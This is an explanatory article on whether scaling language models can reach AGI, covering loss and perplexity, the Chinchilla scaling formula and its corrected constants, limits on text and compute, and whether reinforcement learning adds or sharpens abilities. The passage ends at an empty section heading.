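# Whether scaling is enough for AGI, and whether AI models gain new abilities or sharpen old ones

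## What the dispute is about and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work. The scaling hypothesis is the claim that developers can reach AGI, or come very near it, by building larger versions of existing models and training them with more data and computing power. Critics reply that current systems lack some ingredient that scaling will not supply. A related dispute is whether training gives a model new abilities, such as step-by-step reasoning, or makes weak abilities it already had more reliable.

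Both disputes are mostly about large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude.

### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. It takes in text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, developers run the network over an enormous body of text and other data. At each position, an algorithm compares the network's probabilities with the actual next token, then adjusts the weights slightly so that the network would give that token a higher probability.

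Suppose a model is given the sentence "She put the ice cream in the freezer so that it would not melt" up to the word "not", and it assigns "melt" a probability of 0.5. The loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, −ln 0.5, or about 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.9 the loss would be about 0.11, and at 0.01 about 4.6. A model's loss is the average of these token losses over many tokens, preferably from text that it did not see in training, so that memorising does not help. The exponential of the loss is the perplexity. An average loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens every time.

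OpenAI released figures of this kind for its own models in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, put GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, at a log-perplexity (another name for the loss) of about 0.99, GPT-4 at about 0.91 and the newest models below 0.8. *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reported that the test text came from OpenAI's internal code, so the numbers do not carry over to ordinary prose. If the figures are in nats, the typical probability that the model gave the correct token rose from about 37% to about 45%. That gain looks modest compared with the difference between an early chatbot and systems that, by OpenAI's account, now have "transformative capabilities" in mathematics and cybersecurity.

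Compute is the number of arithmetic operations needed to train or run a model. Training compute grows with the number of parameters and the amount of data.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may answer it or add more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Post-training covers all the training that follows. Developers train the model to imitate chosen examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. When an automatic check determines the reward, for instance by running a program against its tests, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

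After that, the developer normally freezes the weights. Sceptics stress that the finished model does not keep learning from experience as an animal does, a point the AI news site Transformer explains in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. The model can use the text in front of it, and it can use more compute on a question by writing a longer chain of thought (the intermediate steps before an answer), but its weights don't change.

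### Where the scaling hypothesis came from

The usual starting point is *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Looking back over 70 years of AI research, Sutton argued that building human knowledge into programs repeatedly helped at first and then stalled, while general methods kept improving as computation became cheaper. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to build in human understanding of the game, but the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. The same pattern appeared in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained expert knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Sutton named search and learning as two methods that seem to scale without limit.

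The essay does not discuss language models or claim that any particular method will lead to AGI. Someone can agree with all of it and still think that next-token prediction is the wrong general method to scale up.

The test case was GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020. It had much the same design as its predecessor, GPT-2, but 117 times as many parameters (175 billion). OpenAI had trained it only to predict text, yet it could translate, do some arithmetic and unscramble anagrams after seeing a few examples in its prompt. The independent writer Gwern Branwen had expected the gains from size to be flattening by around 100 billion parameters, but they were not. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen (2020) concluded more generally that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can train ever larger networks and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge "as the easiest way to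 optimize for all the tasks & data".

Branwen argues that the last small reductions in loss should be worth the most. The loss here is measured in bits per character, so the figures can't be compared with OpenAI's. A random guesser needs 8 bits for each character. Learning which letters are common brings that to about 5, learning which words exist to 3 or 4, and learning which words tend to appear together to a little under 3. At about 2 bits, sentences begin to make sense. After that, the remaining errors are rare and hard to fix. Always picking the right pronoun for someone named Janelle, rather than guessing "he" or "she" at random, lowers the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. Keeping track of whether someone in a story is alive or dead lowers it by far less. Yet people, whom Branwen puts at around 0.7 bits, do better than models in just these cases, where prediction takes causal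 reasoning, common sense or an understanding of other minds.

Branwen also recognized a gap in this argument. It shows that a good enough predictor would have to be intelligent, but not that training will ever produce one. There might not be enough text in the world, the models might have to be impossibly large, or each gain in accuracy might come from learning more surface facts. GPT-3 eased these worries, but Branwen still said that nobody knew what abilities the next big drop in loss would bring. Six years later, Pachocki likewise acknowledged that it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss.

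Few researchers were impressed by the GPT-3 paper when it came out. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Branwen recalled "much scoffing" about the waste of training such a large model for moderate gains on benchmarks.

### Three claims about scale

People who argue about whether "scaling works" are often defending or attacking different claims.

The strong claim is that current methods, scaled up, are enough to reach AGI. Evidence against it would be loss that stopped falling as compute grew, or an important ability that stayed flat while loss kept falling. The claim would also be wrong, though less visibly, if AGI arrived mainly through changes in method. OpenAI's loss figures give some reason to take that last possibility seriously. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, fits a line to them and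 finds that loss fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then about seven times faster. During the slow period, OpenAI developed GPT-4's early chain-of-thought ability into dedicated reasoning models, an advance that is hard to credit to lower pretraining loss alone. The analysis plots loss against release date, not compute, so the faster fall since then could be due to larger training runs, better methods or both.

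The weaker claim is that scale plus ordinary engineering is enough. Ordinary engineering means cleaner data, more reinforcement learning, tools, longer thinking time and many small fixes. Much of what people call belief in scaling is belief in this weaker claim. In *Will scaling work?* (2023), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel set out the debate as a dialogue between an invented Believer and an invented Skeptic. He ended by giving a 70% chance that scaling, algorithmic progress and better hardware would together produce AGI by 2040.

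An ability that stays near zero through several generations of larger models, despite determined efforts to engineer around the gap, would count against the weaker claim. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) reported one candidate in *A Definition of AGI*. They scored models on ten abilities from a standard theory of human cognition, with 100% representing a well-educated adult. GPT-4 got 27% overall and GPT-5 got 57%, but both got 0% for long-term memory storage, the capacity to keep learning new information. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, and engineers can give a model notes and files to consult. The two sides disagree in large part about whether that amounts to memory or only makes up for the lack of it.

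Sceptics claim that AGI needs a new principle of learning. Some blame the architecture and others the training, but according to Transformer, they all believe that human minds have some basic component that text and a bigger network cannot recreate. Their favourite example is the human ability to learn from little experience. A teenager in Florida can get a driving licence after 50 supervised hours, while Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles.

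A system built on the existing recipe would count against this claim if it did what supposedly required the new principle. This test works only if the sceptic has said in advance what that is, and if outsiders know how the developer built the system, which they often do not. ARC Prize, an organisation that designs tests of reasoning on unfamiliar problems, made a prediction of roughly this kind. It expected AI systems to need more moves than people to work out an unfamiliar game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median successful human on 96% of levels. This result weakens the sceptical claim but does not refute it, because the games are small and have fixed rules.

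The border between the weaker and the sceptical claims is blurry. Reinforcement learning is decades old, but applying it to chains of thought changed what language models could do, which a sceptic might call a new principle and an optimist might call engineering. The line could reasonably be drawn at how a system learns. A system that learns in a long training phase and then runs on frozen weights still follows the existing recipe, even if it uses many tools, while one that keeps learning in use from a handful of examples would go beyond it. Branwen's terms add to the confusion. His "weak scaling hypothesis" was the view he attributed to DeepMind in 2020, that researchers must first find the right algorithms for each part of a mind and can then enlarge each part. Despite its name, that view is closer to the sceptical claim.

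### New abilities or sharper ones

In 2023, Patel's Skeptic character objected that reinforcement learning is good at bringing out abilities a model already has, but that nobody had shown it could raise the model's underlying ability. This objection connects the two disputes. Researchers call it sharpening when training makes a model more likely to give answers it could already produce, but adds no new ones.

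If a base model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, reinforcement learning can reward that success and make it common, but if the model never solves the problem, there is nothing to reward. So if training only sharpens existing abilities, it can't take a model beyond what the base model can already do. Any further progress has to come from pretraining, and the Skeptic thought the world was running out of good text for that. If reinforcement learning can add abilities, developers have another way to turn compute into progress without relying on people to write more text.

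Patel's Believer answered that once training has raised a model's success rate on a 500-line programming task from 1 in 100 to 90 in 100, the model will occasionally complete a 1,000-line task, and training can then start on that. Repeated sharpening could therefore take a model far beyond its original abilities. This depends on whether mastering the shorter task really does enable the model to occasionally complete the longer one.

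Someone can believe in sharpening and still think scale matters. Pachocki describes prompting, finetuning and reinforcement learning as ways to "elicit the latent capabilities" of a pretrained model, and he thinks pretraining progress is the key to the whole field. An early sceptical post on the forum LessWrong, *larger language models may disappoint you*, also treated later gains as elicitation. It predicted that larger models would more readily produce text that sounds like abstract reasoning, without being "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. The two views differ on what a larger base model contains.

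"New" itself has at least three meanings in these arguments.

An ability can be new to the weights, meaning that the earlier model would not have shown it under any prompt in any practical number of attempts. The limit is necessary because a language model gives almost every string of text some probability, however tiny, and so could produce almost any answer given enough attempts. Whether an ability counts as new in this sense therefore depends on how many attempts are practical.

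An ability can be new to the whole system even when the model's weights are unchanged. ARC-AGI-3, the set of games on which ARC Prize tested Astra, illustrates this. Under ARC Prize's standard harness (the software that controls what information a model receives and keeps between moves), Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and its best score was 62.7%. Under a harness that preserved its hidden reasoning and compressed long histories, its best score was 99.9%. Thinking time also mattered, as Astra scored 17.5% on the standard harness at its "low" reasoning setting. In another set-up, Astra could run code, and it wrote its own maze solver and a module to predict the movements of patrols. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together.

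An ability can also be newly reliable. Small gains in reliability compound over many steps. A model that gets each step of a 20-step job right 90% of the time finishes about one job in eight, while a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about four in five. A user would say that only the second model can do the job, even though both can do every step.

A researcher may be right that reinforcement learning gave a model no new abilities, even if an engineer is also right that last year's systems could not do the work this model does.

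### What counts as AGI

The scaling question means quite different things under two definitions of AGI in use in 2026. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Caporal, *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings*). ARC Prize defines it as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

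Under the charter's definition, a system can learn its skills in any way. A model that needed a huge amount of text to learn each skill would still qualify if it could do the work, which suits people who expect scale and engineering to be enough. ARC Prize defines AGI by how efficiently a system learns, so its definition requires the ability that many sceptics think is missing. A model that learned inefficiently could take over most office work and still not count as AGI under this definition.

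After Astra's release in September 2026, people disagreed about whether AGI had arrived. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reported that OpenAI had declared the AGI era on the strength of the 99.9% score on ARC Prize's test. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. ARC Prize said it was not claiming that. Two months later, the business-school professor Ethan Mollick used a milder standard, which required an AI to be as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks a person can do on a computer. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he judged that Anthropic's newest model "almost" met that standard.

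Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He checked it against five families of AGI definition, and it held only under the family based on task performance. He reached no verdict under the economic family, which includes the charter's definition, for lack of evidence that the systems were replacing labour. He did all the scoring himself, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the verdicts are open to challenge and predate the latest models.

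In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas argues that the first large language models were already AGI. He separates how general a system is from how good it is, so those models could be general despite being clumsy, while a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. Joscha Bach, a veteran of the field whom Musser also interviewed, objects that a truly intelligent system would not need to consume the entire internet first.

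## How compute and data lower a model's loss, and how far both can grow

A few months before OpenAI announced GPT-3, its researchers measured how much a model gains from size. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers (the type of neural network behind nearly all language models) with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text, then measured each model's loss on text it hadn't been trained on. The loss followed a power law, so multiplying the parameters, data or compute by a given factor always lowered the loss by a corresponding fixed percentage. Doubling the parameters lowered it by 5%, and ten times the compute, used efficiently, lowered it by about 11%.

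The compute trend held over eight orders of magnitude. The network's design hardly mattered by comparison. With the number of parameters fixed, changing the ratio of the network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent. A developer could therefore train some small models, draw a line through their losses and make a good guess at the loss of a model too expensive to try out.

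Kaplan and colleagues did not see the loss level off at the top of the range they tested, but they noted that it had to do so before reaching zero. Part of any text is unpredictable, such as whether a writer's next word will be "big" or "large".

### The Chinchilla formula

Kaplan and colleagues also used the laws to recommend that developers with ten times the compute train a model about 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much data. Developers roughly followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, and all three trained on about 300 billion tokens.

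Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded instead that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. They traced much of the disagreement to the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights, which developers lower gradually over a training run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every model, so a loss measured partway through a run came from a model whose learning rate was still too high. This made short training runs look less effective than they could be, which skewed the earlier advice. Most of the models in the earlier study were also very small.

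Hoffmann and colleagues summed up their runs in one formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. The other five letters are constants fitted to the results.

- E is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have, because text is partly unpredictable. No amount of scale removes it.
- A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite number of parameters. It shrinks as the model grows.
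- B/D^β is the extra loss from having seen a finite amount of text. It shrinks as the data grows.

The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, A/N^α is about 0.083 and B/D^β is about 0.163. Adding both to E gives a predicted loss of about 1.94.

Making the model ten times larger and training it on ten times the data takes 100 times the compute. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D operations, because each parameter requires roughly two operations per token for the prediction and four for the correction. The size term falls to 0.038 and the data term to 0.086, for a predicted loss of about 1.81. The model's perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would leave it equally uncertain, falls from 6.9 to 6.1.

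For Gopher, the formula's size term is only about 0.05 but its data term is about 0.25, so most of the avoidable loss came from too little text. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by using Gopher's compute budget to train Chinchilla, which has the 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of the example above. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and beat it on almost every test. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher scored 60.0%.

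The formula's published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a chart, reading each run's loss from the colour of its dot, and refitted the formula. The published version did not fit this data, partly because Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a model trained on 100 billion tokens. Their fitting program had also stopped before it reached the best fit, as they later confirmed. The program produced a margin of error so narrow that, by Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate, justifying it would have taken some 600,000 training runs, while Hoffmann and colleagues had probably done fewer than 500.

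The corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. The losses below are worked out from both sets.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss, published constants | Loss, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Ten times Chinchilla | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 1.89 |
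| No limit on either | – | – | 1.69 | 1.82 |

With the corrected constants, the formula gives about 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with Chinchilla's own ratio and with the other two methods that Hoffmann and colleagues used. The published constants had implied about 70. The practical advice therefore stays the same, but the forecast for scale changes. A hundredfold increase in compute is now predicted to lower the loss by about 0.09 instead of 0.12, and the floor on the loss is higher.

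The floor depends on the text and how it is cut into tokens. OpenAI's figure of below 0.8 is far under either value of E because it is for computer code, which is more predictable than the web pages and books that Hoffmann and colleagues used. The rule of growing parameters and data together seems to hold across datasets better than the constants do, since Hoffmann and colleagues found nearly the same balance when they repeated the analysis on a different web dataset and on code.

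### What a lower loss costs

The philosopher Toby Ord found the same curves "shockingly unimpressive". His *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025) starts from Kaplan's exponent for compute, 0.050, which means that halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. Kaplan's chart shows this, with the loss falling from 6 to 3 as compute grows a millionfold. The size of the increase is easy to miss because both axes are logarithmic and cropped so that the line runs from corner to corner.

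Ord also points out that the steps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 each took about 70 times the compute. In most fields, he says, people who needed 70 times the resources for each visible improvement would conclude that their approach was failing. He grants that the trend is remarkably smooth, but calls it proof of "poor but predictable scaling". He thinks better algorithms don't solve the problem, because they reduce the compute needed at every point on the curve without making the curve less steep. He told 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation with a podcast, that developers had already achieved one halving, that a second would take another factor of a million, and that scaling would "probably" be over by the third.

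The factor of a million for halving the loss assumes that loss is measured from zero. Under the Chinchilla formula, no amount of compute can halve a loss of 1.94, because the floor is 1.69. Compute can shrink only the gap between the loss and this floor, which represents the errors that no predictor could avoid. In the worked example, 100 times the compute cut that gap from 0.25 to 0.12. With the corrected constants, halving the gap takes about 50 times the compute.

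A factor of 50 or 100 is still large, and the floor is itself an extrapolation, which moved by more than 0.1 when Besiroglu and colleagues redid the fit. Ord also points out that Hoffmann's loss curve flattens out on logarithmic axes instead of staying straight, which he counts as even worse scaling. But any curve that approaches a floor flattens out like this, even if compute is as effective as ever at removing the errors that can be removed.

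The main reply to Ord is that people pay for a model's usefulness, not its loss. If small drops in loss bring large gains in usefulness, returns can be excellent even when loss scales poorly. By the formula, Chinchilla's loss is only about 0.03 to 0.06 nats below Gopher's, depending on the constants, yet it scored 7.6 percentage points higher on MMLU. Some of that gain could have come from the content of the extra training text. Hoffmann and colleagues warned that more training data also raises the chance that test material has leaked into it, although they considered this less of a worry for MMLU. Branwen similarly argues that the last small reductions in loss are worth the most.

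Ord accepts much of this. He writes that AI's effects in the world may scale much better than the technical measures do, and that early believers in scaling were impressed because there was so much room to spend more. A big company could afford a training run thousands of times larger than any before it, and the result might be a system that could do more than half of all human work. But the scaling laws predict only the loss, so they don't show whether lowering it is worth the money.

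### The supply of text

Under the Chinchilla rule, data is as important as chips. If compute grows by a factor of 100, the training text has to grow by a factor of ten, but the amount people write does not increase with AI companies' demand for it.

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimated how much public text there is. The later version of the paper, with figures for 2024, puts Google's index at around 250 billion web pages with about 7,000 bytes of plain text each. At roughly four bytes per token, and allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, they get 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Much of that is junk, and they judged that developers could use between 10% and 40% of it without hurting performance. They then adjusted upwards to an "effective stock" of about 400 trillion tokens, because a model can train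 on the same text several times.

The largest training sets in 2024 held 10 to 15 trillion tokens, and their size had been growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year. At that rate, they would reach the full stock of 400 trillion tokens in four years, so the median estimate for when the stock will be used up is 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032. Training a model on the full stock at 20 tokens per parameter would take about 5×10^28 operations, roughly 2,500 times Ord's figure for GPT-4.

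Developers may hit the limit sooner, because many train smaller models on more text than the Chinchilla ratio recommends. Such a model takes more compute to train to a given loss but less to run. If developers used five times the recommended number of tokens per parameter, they would run out of text about a year earlier, at around 6×10^27 operations.

There are no easy substitutes either. Social media platforms and messaging apps each hold roughly a quadrillion (a thousand trillion) tokens, but using them would delay the problem by only about a year and a half. The text is also of lower quality, several rival companies control it, and training on private messages would gravely violate privacy. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the world's images and video are not enough either. Paying people to write doesn't help much, since ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours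 a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

Villalobos and colleagues thought developers would probably get around the shortage with model-generated text, other kinds of data, or methods that let models learn more from each token, and did not conclude that progress would stop.

### Getting more from the same text

The simplest way to deal with scarce text is to train on it more than once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models to measure how much repetition helps. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained four times on the same 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than a model of the same size trained once on 178 billion different tokens.

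Their formula puts a value on each repetition. If U is the number of different tokens and R the number of times the model repeats them after the first pass, the data is worth

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

fresh tokens, where R* came out at about 15. Four passes (R = 3) are worth 3.7 passes' worth of new text, so the loss from repeating is slight. Sixteen passes are worth about 10.5. Even unlimited repetition is never worth more than 16 times the original text, and in practice it can be harmful. In runs with 44 passes, the loss began to rise partway through, because the model was memorising its training text and getting worse at everything else. Muennighoff and colleagues also mixed in computer code, which let them double the effective amount of data even when they tested only on ordinary language.

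Villalobos and colleagues had already included repetition, at up to five times the raw stock, in their 400 trillion tokens. To get past that figure, developers need another way for models to learn more from each token. They have good reason to look for one, because compute for pretraining has been growing about fourfold a year while the amount of web text grows by about 3%.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how best to train a model on a fixed amount of text, only 200 million tokens, if compute were unlimited. The usual approach of using a larger model and more passes over the text soon made results worse. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, but two changes to the approach improved results.

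One change was much stronger weight decay, a penalty during training that pulls the weights towards zero and so makes it harder for the model to memorise its training text. The best setting for the larger models was about 30 times the usual one, and with it the loss fell steadily as the models grew. The other change was to use an ensemble, which means training several models separately and averaging their predictions. Models that start from different random weights pick up different patterns in the same text, and past a certain size it was better to train two small models than one of twice the size.

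Kim and colleagues estimate that with both changes, a developer could match the loss of the usual approach with 5.17 times less data. They got that number by extending fitted curves to the limit of infinitely many, infinitely large models. The best ensemble they trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, used 3.75 times less data.

Their baseline already repeated its data as many times as was useful, so this saving comes on top of repetition. But if the amount of data used grows 2.4 times a year, even the full factor of 5.17 would delay running out of public text by slightly under two years. That factor was also measured at 200 million tokens, far below the hundreds of trillions in public text. Kim and colleagues found that the saving held up to 1.6 billion tokens, the most they tested. They predict from their curves that it would continue to hold beyond that, though they acknowledge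 that the curves are noisy.

The researchers got a more encouraging result with a model that someone might use in practice. They gave Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, extra pretraining on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models, trained with several passes over 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6% on three mathematics benchmarks. A single model trained in the ordinary way on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%.

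Synthetic data, meaning model-generated text, could be far more plentiful. OpenAI alone was reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in 2024. A year of output at that rate would be close to the amount of high-quality text in Common Crawl, the web archive that most open training sets draw on. But Villalobos and colleagues called the evidence on its usefulness mixed. When researchers repeatedly train each new model on the previous model's output, the text becomes steadily more uniform and less realistic. Mixing in human text reduces the problem. The clearest successes were in mathematics, programming and games, where a program can check the output and discard errors.

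In 2025, Kim and colleagues trained a model with 300 million parameters, had it generate text without any prompt, and then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original. The new model was clearly better than the first, with a loss about as low as they would expect from a single, infinitely large model trained on the original text alone. When they did something similar with an ensemble of eight models, a single small model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

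The generated text can't have contained any facts about the world that were missing from the original 200 million tokens. It probably helped because training on a teacher's text works like averaging two models, an explanation Kim and colleagues take from earlier theoretical work. This kind of synthetic data therefore helps a model learn more from human text but doesn't add new information. Checked answers to mathematics or programming problems do, because the checker supplies information that the model did not have. Training on these answers is also much closer to reinforcement learning than to the pretraining that Kaplan and colleagues studied.

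### Did pretraining stall?

In late 2024, headlines began to say that scaling was dead, and the next year's releases seemed to confirm it. GPT-4.5, a very large model released by OpenAI in February 2025, was widely seen as a disappointment. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, an analyst at the research organisation Epoch AI, says he believes OpenAI itself thought the model was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. Earlier GPT models had each used very roughly 100 times the compute of the one before, and another such step would have taken about 10^27 operations of pretraining. But Epoch estimates that GPT-5, released that summer, used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5.

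Epoch inferred that GPT-5 was smaller than its predecessor, but OpenAI did not announce this. The other compute figures here are also outside estimates, some based on leaks. If they are roughly right, they suggest a shortage of chips more than a failure of the scaling laws.

By You's estimate, OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs (the chips used to train and run models) at the start of 2025, and a training run of 10^27 operations would have taken at least 200,000 of them and probably more. As a rough check, leaked figures suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 older A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. GPT-4 used about 2×10^25 operations by Ord's figure, so a run of 10^27 would be 50 times larger. With newer H100 chips, which You says are about three times as good, it would occupy some 400,000 chips for three months. In You's words, the idea was "pretty irresponsible". OpenAI would have had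 to use most of its chips for a single model while also serving customers, which by one estimate took up 44% of its compute, and running the experiments that decide how to train the next model.

Reinforcement learning on chains of thought was also a better use of the money. It had just begun to work, and for a while it gave comparable gains for a tiny fraction of the cost. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, wrote that pretraining was not dead, but that returns on reasoning would have to fall before pretraining was worth scaling again.

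Grok 4 is harder to reconcile with the strong claim that current methods only need scaling up. According to Transformer, xAI pretrained it on more data than any other model to date, yet it was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought xAI had tried to "brute force their way to a result" while its rivals put more effort into their algorithms. If he is right, size still helps but does not make up for worse algorithms. Loss on web text may also have been the wrong measure of GPT-4.5. People compared it with models that had gone through long training in coding, and the scaling laws do not predict how that training compares with pretraining on web text.

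It is harder to tell from outside whether big runs have been worthwhile since then. OpenAI's loss has fallen faster since early 2026, which could be because it returned to larger pretraining runs after a pause or because its methods improved. Either way, the faster fall is evidence against the simplest version of the claim that pretraining stalled, which is that no further improvement was possible.

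### How far compute can grow by 2030

You's estimate in 2025 was that nobody would do another pretraining run of 10^27 operations until 2027. It is doubtful that anyone had already done one. Some people think xAI had, but other estimates put its run closer to 10^26. If he is right, the largest runs will have grown about 50-fold in the four years after GPT-4, or around 2.7 times a year, well below the fourfold annual growth that people often quote.

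The projection for 2030 depends heavily on the growth rate. Starting from 10^27 operations in 2027 and growing 2.7 times a year, the largest run in 2030 would use about 2×10^28. At four times a year, it would use about 6×10^28. According to You, fivefold growth a year, enough for a model 100 times larger every three years, might be feasible but ambitious. That rate would give a little over 10^29 operations. He regarded tenfold growth a year as unrealistic.

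In 2025, companies could commit money to AI compute faster than they could build the data centres and power lines it required. Microsoft planned to invest $80 billion in AI data centres that year, Alphabet had raised its planned capital spending to $85 billion, and OpenAI had signed deals that could commit it to more than $1 trillion over time. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would have more than a million GPUs running by the end of the year. But Villalobos and colleagues noted that American grids were already struggling to meet demand from data centres, and that upgrading transmission often takes many years of planning and construction. A very large training run also works best on a single site. In 2025, xAI's Colossus, in Memphis, was thought to be the only data centre big enough for a run of 10^27 operations. Any other company would have had to link several sites,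 which wastes some of the compute.

Villalobos and colleagues expect public text to run out when training runs reach 5×10^28 operations. A run that size would need about 20 million H100 chips for three months, based on the leaked GPT-4 figures. Newer chips are faster, so it would take fewer of them, but still far more than the million Altman promised.

Compute and text may therefore both reach their limits around 2030. If the largest runs stay behind the old trend, the text will last longer than Villalobos and colleagues expected. At the Chinchilla ratio, a run of 10^27 operations needs about 58 trillion tokens, roughly a seventh of the stock they estimated.

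The Chinchilla formula gives a rough idea of how much room for improvement would be left by then. With the published constants, a model with 20 trillion parameters, trained on 400 trillion tokens, would have a loss of about 1.74, against a floor of 1.69. With the corrected constants, its loss would be about 1.84, against a floor of 1.82. Either way, its loss above the floor would be less than a fifth of Chinchilla's. The second decimal place is not very reliable, because this run would use some 80,000 times as much compute as Chinchilla's. But if the curve holds even approximately, developers would need better data or a better way of learning from it to lower the loss much further.

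## Whether lower loss brings greater ability

According to the Chinchilla formula, even a training run on all public text would end with a loss only 0.1 to 0.2 nats below Chinchilla's. Whether that drop is worth the money depends on what a model has to learn to achieve it.

### Prediction and compression

The main reason to expect large gains in ability from small drops in loss is that the words in a text depend on the events and intentions behind them. The name a detective gives for the culprit depends on the clues the author planned, and the next move in a record of a chess game depends on what the player was trying to do. A model that can work out who did it, or what a strong player would do, will guess the name or the move better than one that knows only which words tend to follow which.

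Predicting a text can also be harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists large numbers, each followed by the two primes that multiply to give it. The writer could simply choose the primes first and multiply them. A model that reads the large number first has to factor it to predict the primes. Some widely used encryption relies on how hard this is for big enough numbers. Similarly, to predict the results in a physics paper, a model would have to know how the experiment turned out. So the abilities a model could learn from prediction aren't limited to those of the people who wrote its training text.

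But as Branwen recognized, this doesn't show that training will produce such a predictor. A real model can fail to factor the numbers, guess the digits more or less at random and still have a very low average loss.

Information theory makes the argument more exact. Arithmetic coding can store a token in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave it. A token with a probability of one half takes one bit, and one with a probability of one eighth takes three. Anyone with the same model can reverse the process and recover the text. The length of the compressed file is therefore about the sum of the model's losses on all the tokens, converted from nats to bits, so a model with a lower loss compresses the text into a smaller file.

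Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.94 nats per token equals 2.8 bits per token. At roughly four bytes per token, its 1.4 trillion tokens of training text take up 5.6 terabytes, and compressing them with the model would reduce that to about 0.5. Decompressing the text also requires the model, but 70 billion parameters at two bytes each add only 0.14 terabytes. The model is much too small to hold a copy of the text, so most of the saving has to come from regularities that recur throughout the text.

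The team that built GPT-4.5 also thinks of pretraining as compression, according to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*. The article connects this view to Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives shorter programs more weight. No computer can carry it out in full. It gives good reason to expect a better compressor to generalise better, but it doesn't show which regularities a neural network will find. A network can compress text a great deal by learning spelling, grammar and common facts. Evidence is therefore needed to link compression to intelligence, even though its link to prediction is mathematical.

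### What the average hides

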